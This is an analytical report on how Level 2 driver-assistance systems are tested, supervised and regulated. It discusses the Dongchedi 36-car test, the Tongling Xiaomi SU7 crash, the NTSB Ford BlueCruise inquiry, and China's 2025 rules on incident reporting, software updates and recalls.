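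The whole reduction from 400 million to 20,000 comes from three estimated probabilities. If the driver behind reacts too late in 1 case in 5, the test has to be four times as long. The example also assigns the whole allowance of deaths to false braking, but a real car can cause a crash in many ways, and engineers have to divide the allowance among them.

Scenario testing separates how often a dangerous situation occurs from how often the car fails in it. Say a stopped truck blocks the lane once every 100,000 kilometers, and the carmaker wants no more than one failure per 100 million kilometers. The car can then fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped truck. By the same rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a failure would show this, whereas ordinary driving would require 300 million kilometers.

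To test the whole system, engineers list the situations the car will meet, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the car's response and add up the expected failures. This works only if the list omits nothing important. It also assumes that the car behaves smoothly between tested cases, so that if it stops from 80 and 100 km/h, it also stops from 90. Betschinske and colleagues report that cars don't always behave this way, and they found no agreed figure for how complete the list has to be.

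Simulation makes thousands of test runs practical, but models of sensors and surroundings are still too crude to replace road tests entirely. Many companies therefore replay recordings from real drives through new software. During development, this can avoid the need for a separate road test after each software change, as long as the sensors stay the same. A different camera or camera position changes the software's input, which is again a reason to run a full road test. This matters when a company puts one system into 21 models at once, as BYD did.

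Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often a car will collide. Engineers measure how close the car came to a collision on many occasions, fit a curve to the nearest misses and extrapolate to actual collisions. Studies using this method got results in line with traffic statistics after much less driving, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

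Redundant sensors can shorten testing too. Suppose a car detects obstacles separately with cameras and with lidar, and each channel misses 1 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss an obstacle only once in 100 million times, and engineers can test each channel to the easier 1-in-10,000 target. Independence is a strong assumption, since thick fog can impair both. Still, a carmaker that removes the lidar to save money can no longer rely on this argument, so the cheaper car may need *more* testing.

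### The driver is part of the test

So far this section has considered the system without its driver. At Level 2, the crash rate depends on both, and the drivers in a carmaker's test fleet are not much like its customers.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometers. Professional test drivers catch all but 1 in 10,000 of these mistakes, so the test fleet crashes once per 100 million kilometers. If ordinary owners miss 1 in 100, they crash once per million. The carmaker then improves the system until it makes a mistake only every 100,000 kilometers, but the owners relax and miss 1 in 10, so they still crash once per million kilometers. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a tenfold improvement in the software need not make the car any safer.

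A carmaker can count how often its test drivers step in, which is a good measure of the software. To estimate a crash rate from that count, it also has to know how often customers would have stepped in. That requires trials lasting weeks or months, so that ordinary people have time to get used to the system. ISO 21448 treats a failure to detect or limit foreseeable misuse by the driver as a shortcoming of the system itself. Euro NCAP (2024), which rates cars for European buyers, assesses both how much help the assistance gives and how well it keeps the driver engaged.

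### Where a price war would bite

Since buyers notice frequent faults but not rare ones, companies are most likely to cut the work whose absence nobody will notice for years. Testing rare scenarios is an obvious candidate, because each one costs about as much to stage as a common one but affects far fewer drivers. Checking a simulator against real runs is another, since the simulator produces results either way. Trials with ordinary drivers take months, which a company racing a competitor to market may not have. More testing at the end can't fully make up for a rushed design. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, argue that engineers have to analyze safety from the first concept onward, while they can still change the design.

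Software updates make testing a recurring expense. The rule of three strictly applies to one fixed version of the software, so a changed version starts again at zero kilometers. To avoid starting over, engineers argue that the change left most of the system unaffected. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps: assess what the change affects, rerun earlier tests to see whether the change broke anything, validate the system again and update the written case for its safety. The first step saves the most money because it identifies the tests the company can skip.

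That step is much harder with an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. In older designs, separate programs recognize objects, predict their movements and plan the route. If engineers change only the route planner, they can show that object recognition is the same as before. An end-to-end model isn't divided this way, and its behavior at roundabouts and roadworks depends on many of the same internal numbers. Retraining it for roundabouts changes those numbers, and engineers can't inspect the network to find out whether its behavior at roadworks was affected. Nolte and colleagues explain that a slight change in such a model's input can produce a large change in its behavior. Engineers therefore have no sound basis for deciding in advance that a given test is unnecessary.

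The obvious way to test new software is to rerun it on every recorded drive. A large carmaker with a big library of recordings can do this overnight, which is a real advantage of size. But the library contains only situations that somebody has already recorded, and the recordings don't change with the software's decisions. If the new software would have steered left where the old one went straight, the rest of the footage no longer shows what the car would have encountered. Simulators that redraw the scene solve this if their pictures are realistic enough, so the simulator has to be checked too. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving systems, acknowledge that validated standards for such systems are still lacking.

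### Thirty-six cars and a wild boar

Outsiders rarely see a carmaker's validation results, so a public test in July 2025 attracted a lot of attention. Dongchedi, a car website backed by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, drove 36 cars at staged hazards with driver assistance switched on. It closed a motorway for the test because some systems work only on real roads. The state broadcaster CCTV first presented Dongchedi's film of the test as a joint project and later removed the mention of a partnership, according to Bridging News.

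Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six motorway scenarios:

- the car in front swerves away and reveals a stopped car
- roadworks close the lane
- at night, a parked truck beside roadworks sticks out into the lane
- at night, an unlit car stands across two lanes
- a car joins from a slip road and cuts straight across
- a dummy boar runs over the road.

In a second round, 26 cars faced nine city scenarios in daylight, including children running out from behind scooters, a car reversing into the road and a scooter changing lanes (Electrek, *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*).

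The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). The combined pass rate is 35.3%, slightly below the 35.74% average that Dongchedi published. The "216 crashes" in some headlines is 36 cars multiplied by six motorway scenarios. Many cars did not run all six, and 139 motorway runs failed.

On the motorway, 47% of the cars avoided the truck at night, and only one, Tesla's Model X, avoided the boar. In the city, 11 of 26 cars hit the child dummies. Electrek noted that many systems tried to swerve before they braked, even with traffic alongside, and so lost time they could have used to slow down. Lu Guangquan, a traffic safety expert interviewed in the film, attributed the failures to learned models that had never been trained on such rare situations. Such a model, he said, "knows how to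 drive but not why". He would prefer written rules as a backstop, because engineers can find and correct a faulty rule.

#### Did cheaper cars do worse?

Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* lists the motorway results for each car. Nine of the 36 models had starting prices below about 150,000 yuan at the time: BYD's Seagull, Qin L and Song Pro, the Aion RT, Toyota's bZ3X, the iCAR V23, the Leapmotor C10, the Firefly and a Baojun. Subtracting the results for these nine and the two Teslas from Dongchedi's totals gives the results for the other 25.

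| Cars | Motorway runs passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models starting below about 150,000 yuan | 7 of 45 | 16% |
| 25 more expensive models, without Tesla | 27 of 126 | 21% |
| 2 Teslas | 10 of 12 | 83% |

The cheaper cars did slightly worse, but a gap of five or six points in so few runs could easily be chance. Price was a poor predictor of how individual cars did. The Seagull passed one run of four, while the Mercedes C-Class and BYD's much more expensive Han L passed none. Toyota's bZ3X, at around 140,000 yuan, passed two of six on the motorway but seven of nine in the city, where it came joint second. The Wey Lanshan, a large SUV, was one of the best on the motorway but one of the worst in the city.

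Sensors don't explain the ranking well either. The Teslas won with cameras alone, while the Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of the truck despite its lidar. The Aito M9, the top model of a brand that uses Huawei's system, passed three of six runs but hit the truck that the cheaper M7 avoided. However, Dongchedi did not test in heavy rain or fog, where lidar and radar should help most. The better result of BYD's Denza Z9 GT, three passes out of six, fits the idea that more expensive equipment helps, but the Denza differs from the Seagull in much more than its sensors.

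#### What the makers said, and what one attempt can show

Few carmakers attacked the test openly. Aito and Luxeed, which both work with Huawei, declined to comment, as did Nio, according to The East is Read's *Don't Fear Tesla's Lead*. GAC Toyota advertised its city result. A manager at Voyah, which had no car in the test, said the test had exposed weaknesses across the industry and called for mandatory standards.

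The objections came mainly from bloggers and other critics, who said that speeds and following distances varied between cars, that some scenarios were unrealistically extreme, and that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi answered that conditions were the same for everyone and that it had never meant to rank brands. But it entered only each brand's best car in some of the harder scenarios, so the cars' totals are not strictly comparable.

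A more basic problem is that each car got only one attempt per scenario. A car that passes once could still fail as much as 95% of the time, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The two Teslas, which had the same system, each failed a motorway scenario that the other passed. The test therefore can't show which of two similar cars is safer. Unless the critics are right about the interference, it is much better evidence about the group as a whole, because 139 failures in 183 runs are too many to be due to chance.

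The pass rates also don't translate into crash rates, because the test drivers let the cars carry on where an attentive owner would have braked, and nobody knows how often an owner meets each of these hazards. The results don't show whether the price war made any system worse, since Dongchedi did not run the same test on cars from before it.

Repeating the runs would at least allow a fair comparison between cars. If a car passed one scenario 30 times in a row, that would show it fails the scenario less than about 10% of the time. Testing 36 cars on 15 scenarios this way would take 16,200 runs, compared with the 416 that Dongchedi did. The results would also be out of date after the next software update.

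## Supervision by the driver and the Tongling crash

Dongchedi's test drivers deliberately let the cars handle the staged hazards without intervening. Owners on public roads are supposed to intervene when necessary, so carmakers are relying on them to supervise a system that rarely fails. People do this kind of monitoring badly.

### Why attention lapses

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers much of the research on driver supervision. It is a report on two Ford crashes by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. Supervision is difficult partly because people overlook what they don't expect. In a laboratory experiment where half of the driving clips contained a hazard, participants could usually detect it from less than half a second of footage. In a similar experiment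 where only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, participants who saw the clips briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Watching clips differs from driving, but the results suggest that drivers get worse at catching a system's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

Drivers also learn from experience to trust the system. Someone whose car has handled the same quiet stretch of motorway fifty times has good evidence that it can, and may start looking at a phone there. Reading the manual doesn't prevent this. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the Ford crashes or in the Level 2 crashes it had investigated earlier.

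Studies on real roads have found that drivers handle their phones more and look away for longer when driver assistance is on. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers and found that between 12% and 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. This range suggests that a carmaker's choices affect how well its customers supervise.

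### How long a driver needs

In 2006, Horrey and Wickens used a driving simulator to test the effect of looking away from the road. Participants drove manually and sometimes had to look at something inside the car. On rare occasions, a hazard entered the road just after they looked up, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and nobody crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, the average response took 2 seconds and some participants crashed.

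These people were steering the car themselves. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system would probably take longer, because they may also have to put their hands back on the wheel and work out what the car is doing. TechNode cites NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, for an average response time of 2.3 seconds to an urgent alert when there is no external threat. It also cites Chinese government guidelines from September 2024, which suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control.

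At 116 km/h, a car covers 322 meters in ten seconds. An industry insider quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* said that common camera-based systems detect objects up to about 100 meters ahead, a distance the car covers in about three seconds. Such a system cannot give ten seconds' warning of a barrier that isn't on its map, so the driver must already be watching the road.

### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

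The simpler way to check on drivers is to measure torque, the twisting force of their hands on the steering wheel. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in its hands-on mode shows a warning if it detects no torque for 15 seconds. This method costs carmakers very little because electric power steering already needs a torque sensor to measure how hard the driver is turning.

However, the sensor can't detect where the driver is looking. A driver can hold the wheel while reading messages, or hang a weight on it. Some systems have also accepted very little contact. Before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

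The alternative is a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. It costs more because it is an extra part with its own software, but it measures something much closer to attention. The two Mach-Es in the NTSB's inquiry had such cameras, and the crashes revealed two weaknesses.

Before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station. The car's system warned him if he looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but it restarted the count whenever it detected a glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. It classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, when he looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between.

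In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model and asked him to look at a phone. The system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. Even a camera that could distinguish the two would not detect a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention.

Neither failure came from choosing the cheaper sensor. Ford could have fixed the first in software, for example by requiring a two-second look at the road before the count restarts, as Euro NCAP does for repeated short glances. Customer annoyance may be a bigger obstacle to strict monitoring than sensor cost. Buyers notice at once when a car keeps warning them, so competition may make monitoring more lenient even where a stricter version would cost nothing.

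### The crash near Tongling

On the evening of 29 March 2025, three university students were traveling on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, with navigation-assisted driving on. Their car, which belonged to one student's fiancé, was the Standard version of the SU7, the first car from the phone maker Xiaomi. Barriers diverted traffic around roadworks into a lane on the opposite side of the expressway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three students died.

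#### Xiaomi's log

On 1 April, Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* sets it out almost second by second.

| Time | Entry in Xiaomi's summary |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigation assistance on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car begins to slow |
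| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Impact with the concrete barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |
| 22:45:06 | Xiaomi reaches the owner, who was not in the car |
| 22:47:15 | Ambulance sets out |
| about 23:00 | Rescuers arrive |

Xiaomi estimated the speed at impact at 97 km/h. The system had been on for 17 minutes. The warning to hold the wheel came when the car was almost 15 kilometers from the barrier, seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning. According to KrASIA, such a warning stops only when the driver grips the wheel firmly, so the driver presumably did. The published summary contains nothing about her hands or eyes after that. Her mother told a local news outlet that she had warned her daughter not to rely on the system, and that her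 daughter had answered that the technology was proven.

#### Could the car have stopped?

A car at 116 km/h travels 32.2 meters per second. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs

32.2 × 1 + 32.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 32 + 65 = 97 meters

to stop. The times and speeds in the log imply that the obstacle warning came two to four seconds before impact, with the barrier about 60 to 120 meters away. The table applies the same calculation to other response times and to two distances within that range.

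| Time before hard braking begins | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed, barrier 100 m away | Impact speed, barrier 60 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (the car brakes itself) | 65 m | stops in time | 32 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 97 m | stops in time | 88 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 113 m | 52 km/h | 105 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 129 m | 78 km/h | 116 km/h |
| 2.3 s | 139 m | 90 km/h | 116 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, faster than the averages in the experiments. She did not brake hard, which according to KrASIA typically means pressing the pedal about 60%, and she was steering left at the same time. Full braking would have stopped the car just in time if the barrier was 100 meters away, but if it was 60 meters away, the car would still have hit it at 88 km/h. The published log is too coarse to determine which distance is more accurate.

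An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks long before the warning and slowed down. Whether this was possible at night depends on the signs, lighting and barrier layout, which the log does not record.

Automatic emergency braking apparently never engaged. Experts interviewed by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an article translated by KrASIA, thought it should have cut the speed to 30 or 40 km/h, close to the table's figure for immediate braking at 60 meters. Xiaomi had advertised emergency braking for vehicles ahead at speeds of up to 135 km/h, but TechNode reports that the system did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails, because reacting to them can cause false braking. The navigation assistance did detect an obstacle and began to slow the car, but the log does not record why it did not brake harder.

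#### The missing lidar

The Standard version had eleven cameras, one radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. KrASIA's insider said that camera systems become much less reliable beyond 60 meters, and that lidar is better at detecting objects early. The table shows how much another 40 meters of detection range could help.

After detecting an object, a car still has to recognize that the object is in its way and decide to brake for it. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), for example, the Mach-E's cruise control deliberately ignores stationary vehicles, even when its sensors detect them, because Ford worried that it would brake for signs and bridges. To find out whether lidar would have prevented the Tongling crash, someone would have to drive a car with the same software at the same barrier, with and without lidar.

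Xiaomi probably left lidar out of the Standard version to cut costs, but BYD's announcement of February 2025 can't have caused that decision, because the SU7 had gone on sale the year before. At 215,900 yuan, the Standard version also cost three times as much as a Seagull. The wider price war, which was already under way, may have influenced the decision, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

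#### What officials have established

Nearly everything the public knows about the last seconds comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people understood the crash. The car's owner was skeptical of the company's account, although he confirmed when it had contacted him.

Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that the Tongling authorities had set up a special investigation team. According to Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025), Xiaomi told the press that it had handed over driving and system data. As of December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have published a report. Xiaomi's later recall of the SU7 concerned its driver assistance but did not establish the cause of this crash. An official report could show when the cameras first detected the barrier, where the driver was looking and whether the roadworks had adequate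 signs. Without one, it remains unclear how much of the blame belongs to the system, the driver or the road.

### Chengdu: a crash that is not evidence

Another fatal Xiaomi crash attracted a lot of attention but has no known connection with driver assistance. At about 3 a.m. on 13 October 2025, an SU7 Ultra hit another car in Chengdu, crossed the central median and caught fire. According to the forensic findings in City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), the car was doing 203 km/h three seconds before the impact and 167 km/h when it hit. The speed limit was 80 km/h, according to Gasgoo's *Chengdu Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Accident Appraisal Results Released*, and the police suspected the driver of drinking.

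The driver died in the fire, not from the impact. The collision crushed the battery and cut power to the electronic door handles, which had no mechanical release on the outside. Bystanders could not open the doors. Traffic authorities held the driver fully responsible, but his family argues that Xiaomi shares the blame because of the doors.

The family has raised a serious question about door design, and new Chinese rules will require mechanical releases from 2027. But driver assistance does not appear in any of the reported findings, so the crash should not count as evidence for or against the claim that price competition has made such systems less safe.

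### What an independent inquiry can add

Outsiders can learn much more about a crash when an independent body investigates and publishes its evidence, as the NTSB did for the two Ford crashes. Both cars were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. On 24 February 2024, the Mach-E in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 400 meters, or 12 seconds. Eight days later, the Mach-E in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. The Mach-E was traveling at about 116 km/h in a work zone with a limit of 72 km/h, and its driver had been drinking. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

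Investigators removed the cars' recording modules, scanned the wrecks with lasers, studied phone records and compared the electronic data with witness accounts and police video. They still needed Ford to decrypt much of the data, and without its help neither they nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. But they could check what Ford told them against other evidence. When one module recorded nothing in the San Antonio crash, Ford suggested that the car might have lost power. The NTSB pointed out that police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. Nobody has published a comparable check of Xiaomi's log.

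The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the system, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol and speeding. It criticized Ford's driver monitoring and objected that drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the automatic speed control up to 20 mph above the limit. It also calculated that if the car in San Antonio had started to brake hard 45 meters before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 63 km/h. The risk of a serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76% to less than 1%.

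According to KVIA, Ford's spokesperson replied that the inquiry had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, which was about the system's design.

Ford charges a subscription for BlueCruise's hands-free mode after a free period, and American ratings had compared the system favorably with its rivals, so it was not a cheap extra in a price war either. The difficulty with stationary objects extends beyond Ford and Chinese cars. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

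The closest European equivalent is *Who is in control?*, a 2019 Dutch Safety Board report that drew on several crashes. Among the problems the board identified, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Collisions involving “Autopilot”-style driver assistance systems* (ETSC, 2019), were that drivers overestimate, misunderstand and misuse the systems. The board also found, according to the European information site Connected Automated Driving, that driver assistance is often not fully mature when it goes on sale and that carmakers develop it further afterwards. In April 2022 the board and ETSC wrote to the European Commission about Level 2 systems. ETSC (2022) complained that many of their earlier concerns remained unaddressed. Europe seems to have produced no later inquiry of this kind into crashes with navigation-assisted driving.

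None of these inquiries is known to have traced a crash to a decision to save money. None of the NTSB's 20 findings mentions such a decision, and most of the choices it criticized in Ford's system would have cost little to change. The Dutch board's finding about immature systems comes closer, since it fits companies in a hurry to sell, but the board published it years before the Chinese price war. The lack of a known link is only weak evidence that money played no part. The NTSB concentrated on the cars, the drivers and the rules, and data from an airbag module would not show whether a company had cut its testing budget.

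## Incident reporting, software updates and recalls after sale

An inquiry like the NTSB's examines one or two crashes in detail and takes about two years. To find out whether a system fails too often across a whole fleet, regulators need field monitoring. That monitoring has to work quickly, because a million owners can drive hundreds of millions of kilometers in weeks.

### Crashes, kilometers and causes

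Suppose carmaker A reports 30 crashes with driver assistance on and carmaker B reports 20. A's customers drove 300 million kilometers with the system on and B's drove 100 million, so B's cars crashed twice as often per kilometer. Investigators then find that in 3 of A's crashes and 12 of B's, another driver hit the back of a car waiting at a traffic light. Without those crashes, A's rate is 0.9 crashes per 10 million kilometers and B's is 0.8, so the two are nearly the same.

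The comparison therefore requires a count of events, a measure of how much people used the system, and a cause for each event. Someone other than the carmaker has to see all three, because a company can make its record look better by changing how it counts events, measures use or assigns causes.

### The notice of February 2025

On 25 February 2025, China's industry ministry and its market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), issued a notice on cars with combined driver assistance and over-the-air updates. According to the official explanation of the notice, they had been working on the subject since 2023 and had published a draft in August 2024, so the notice was not a reaction to BYD, which had announced God's Eye for its whole range two weeks before the notice came out. The Tongling crash happened about a month after the notice.

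Carmakers must report any collision or similar accident that happens while driver assistance is in use. The notice's reporting annex gives them 48 hours, or 24 if the accident injured or killed someone or had a major social impact. The deadline runs from the time of the accident, so a company that first hears of a crash after 48 hours has already missed it. The deadline is realistic for connected cars. After the Tongling crash, Xiaomi reached the owner 38 seconds after the car placed its emergency call.

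The accident report covers the car's sensors, its history of repairs and software updates, the state of the system at the time, any video, the weather and the road signs. It also gives the number of earlier accidents with the same model. The company adds its initial assessment of the cause and of whether driver assistance played a part, along with the improvements it plans to make.

Every quarter, carmakers also report how many of their cars have driver assistance, and for how many hours and kilometers it was active. With these figures they list less serious events:

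- the system switched itself off because it detected a fault
- it switched itself off because the car had left its operating conditions
- it started to bring the car to a safe stop, for instance because the driver ignored its warnings.

The authorities are therefore supposed to receive data on both crashes and kilometers driven, but the listed events are all ones that the system detected. If the cameras miss a stalled truck and the driver brakes in time, the car has detected no fault or limit, so the incident need not be reported, even though engineers would want to know about such a near miss. A system that is good at detecting its own limits will also switch itself off more often, and may look worse in the quarterly figures than one that keeps driving past them. The reports go to the ministry and SAMR, and the annex doesn't require anyone to publish them.

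The notice also requires carmakers to submit test reports on how their systems perform before approval. Where no national standard exists, the official explanation lets a company test its product against its own specification. China had no mandatory standard for combined driver assistance at the time, so the exception was broad. After approval, in what officials call sandbox supervision, a company spends up to 24 months looking for unknown hazards under SAMR's guidance. The 2022 notice that set up the sandbox made it voluntary. Under the 2025 notice's technical guidelines, companies are expected to do this deep testing early in mass sales, so some of the search for hazards takes place while customers are already driving the cars.

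### Four classes of update

An over-the-air update can change a car's behavior as much as a new model year can, so the notice classifies updates by what they change.

| What the update does | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters as they are | File the update with the authorities, then send it |
| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the changed product and file the update first |
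| Concerns automated driving (Level 3 or above) | Get approval under the rules for new products |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

In every class, the company must tell owners what will change and get their consent before installing anything.

Carmakers have an incentive to pass off recalls as routine updates. A carmaker that finds that its cars fail to detect roadside barriers could register a recall and halt sales, or it could send out an update with "improved obstacle recognition" and keep selling, leaving no public record of a defect. SAMR has required companies to register software repairs of defects as formal recalls since 2020, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver-Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). The 2025 notice repeats the ban on hiding defects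 this way and requires the ministry and SAMR to share their files on updates, so that officials can compare what a company changed with the crashes it reported. A draft follow-up notice from August 2025 would also forbid carmakers from sending customers insufficiently tested software.

The penalties are weak. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a law firm's guide to the notice, says that the notice sets no penalties of its own, so the general rules apply. A company that conceals information from the ministry gets a warning. One that fails to file a recall plan is ordered to file it, and is fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan only if it still refuses. The fine for obstructing a defect investigation is 500,000 to 1 million yuan, again only after a company ignores an order. For the small carmaker in the earlier example, which makes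 100,000 cars a year, the highest of these fines comes to 10 yuan a car, compared with the 5,000 yuan a car it would save by skipping validation.

In severe cases of obstruction, the authorities can also confiscate illegal gains and revoke a license, which no company could ignore. Halting sales is expensive too. But a company has to halt sales only after somebody has called the problem a defect, so the rule punishes companies that admit defects more reliably than those that hide them.

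### From a crash to a test

SAMR's recall centre turns crash reports into test scenarios and, according to Gasgoo, collects the dangerous situations in a database. The technical guidelines encourage carmakers to help build such a database, with scenarios from accidents, system failures, known defects and particularly complex traffic. In the sandbox phase, companies are supposed to recreate past road incidents and test how their own systems perform.

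For a crash like Tongling, engineers would take the road layout, barrier positions, lighting and car's speed from the report and rebuild the scene on a track or in a simulator. They could then replace the concrete barriers with cones or add rain, because a system that handles one barrier may still hit a different one. One company's crash can therefore improve all its competitors' cars. This matters in a price war because no carmaker has much reason to pay for knowledge that its rivals will also use.

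Scenarios are added to the library late, though, because somebody usually has to crash first. The library also has the same gap as the quarterly reports, since it is least likely to include situations where drivers regularly step in to prevent a crash without the system detecting a problem.

### The recall of 116,887 Xiaomis

On 19 September 2025, SAMR announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 Standard-version SU7s built between 6 February 2024 and 30 August 2025. That was nearly a third of all SU7s delivered, according to Wu (2025) in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. Jiemian News reported in *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* that some cars might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle rare extreme scenarios when motorway navigation was on, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in.

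This description would fit almost any Level 2 system because it does not specify an obstacle, a speed or a failure rate. The recall covered only the Standard version, which has no lidar, so the defect may have involved the limits of its cameras, but the published descriptions do not address this. They also do not connect the defect to the Tongling crash. The production dates show that Xiaomi was still building cars with the defective software five months after the crash. The date when the company first recognized the defect is not public.

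Xiaomi fixed the recalled cars with a free over-the-air update, so owners did not have to take them in for repair. The fix was part of HyperOS 1.10.0, the company's big autumn update, which also changed assisted driving, the cabin software and safety features, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 110,000 SU7 Standard Edition EVs, Pushes Autumn OTA Upgrade* (2025). Asianet Newsable reported that Xiaomi also sent this version to its other model, the YU7, which was not part of the recall.

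Bundling a repair with new features makes the repair harder to judge. If SU7s have fewer or more crashes after the update, outsiders can't tell whether the repair or something else in the update was responsible. Neither Xiaomi nor SAMR appears to have published how the company tested the repair, including which scenarios it ran, how many times, and how the old software had done in the same ones. Without those details, the public has to take it on trust that the new software is better.

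It was the SU7's second software recall of the year. In January, Xiaomi had updated the parking assistance of about 30,000 cars.

### When repair costs almost nothing

Repairing cars through software updates improves safety. A workshop recall depends on owners reading a letter and giving up their car for a day, and some never do. An update can reach nearly every connected car within weeks, except those whose owners withhold consent. But if fixing a mistake after the sale costs almost nothing, a company has less reason to pay to find it beforehand.

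An invented example shows how the two effects compare. A company sells 100,000 cars with a hidden defect that causes one serious crash per 50 million kilometers driven with assistance on. Each owner drives 10,000 kilometers a year with assistance on, so the fleet covers a billion kilometers and has 20 such crashes a year. The defect is discovered after one year. Workshops would repair 70% of the cars, evenly over the next twelve months, while a software update would repair all of them within one month. Before the launch, the company could have paid 20 million yuan for a test with a 50% chance of catching the defect. The table gives the expected number of serious crashes in the two years after the sale.

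| | Workshop repair | Repair by update |
|---|---|---|
| Company skips the test | 33 | 20.8 |
| Company runs the test | 16.5 | 10.4 |

Updates prevent over a third of the crashes whether or not the company runs the test. But a company that can fix its cars by update may decide not to run it. If a workshop repair costs 1,000 yuan a car, repairing 70,000 cars costs 70 million yuan. The test saves 35 million of that on average, so it pays for itself. If an update costs 10 yuan a car, the test saves only half a million yuan, and a company that considered only repair costs would skip it. The result would be 20.8 crashes with updates and no test, compared with 16.5 with workshop repairs and the test.

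The outcome depends mostly on how soon the defect is discovered. If that takes three months instead of a year, the untested car with updates has 5.8 crashes by the end of the first year of repairs, and the tested car with workshop repairs has 9. The two have the same number of crashes if discovery takes about seven months. Cheap repair is therefore most valuable in a country where the regulator receives crash reports quickly and reads them. The SU7 had been on sale for about 18 months when SAMR announced the recall.

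A real company would also consider lawsuits, lost sales and its reputation. The damage was probably modest for Xiaomi, whose shares fell by 1.14% in Hong Kong after the announcement, according to Caixin Global, which is an ordinary movement. Owners may also have little leverage. The Standard's *China mandates regulatory approvals for autonomous driving software upgrades* noted that after a recall by update, it is often unclear whether a driver could return the car for a refund. To confirm the argument about incentives, somebody would have to show that carmakers test less before launch once they can send updates, and nobody seems to have published such figures.

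### Huawei's 15.785 billion kilometers

Some companies voluntarily publish usage figures. According to a safety report from Huawei's driver-assistance division, quoted by Gasgoo, customers had driven 15.785 billion kilometers with assistance on. Active users made up 97.5% of the total over the first six months of 2026, but 94.6% in September alone and about 90% during the National Day holiday in October.

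The shares fall as the period gets shorter, as one would expect if a single use is enough to count somebody as an active user. They would then be a poor measure of how much people rely on the system. The 60.8% of distance that one software version covers is a better measure.

The total distance would be very useful alongside a count of deaths. At the American average of one death per 134 million kilometers, 15.785 billion kilometers would involve about 118 deaths, enough to estimate a death rate to within about a fifth. But the figures that Gasgoo quotes include no crashes, so they are evidence of popularity and not of safety.

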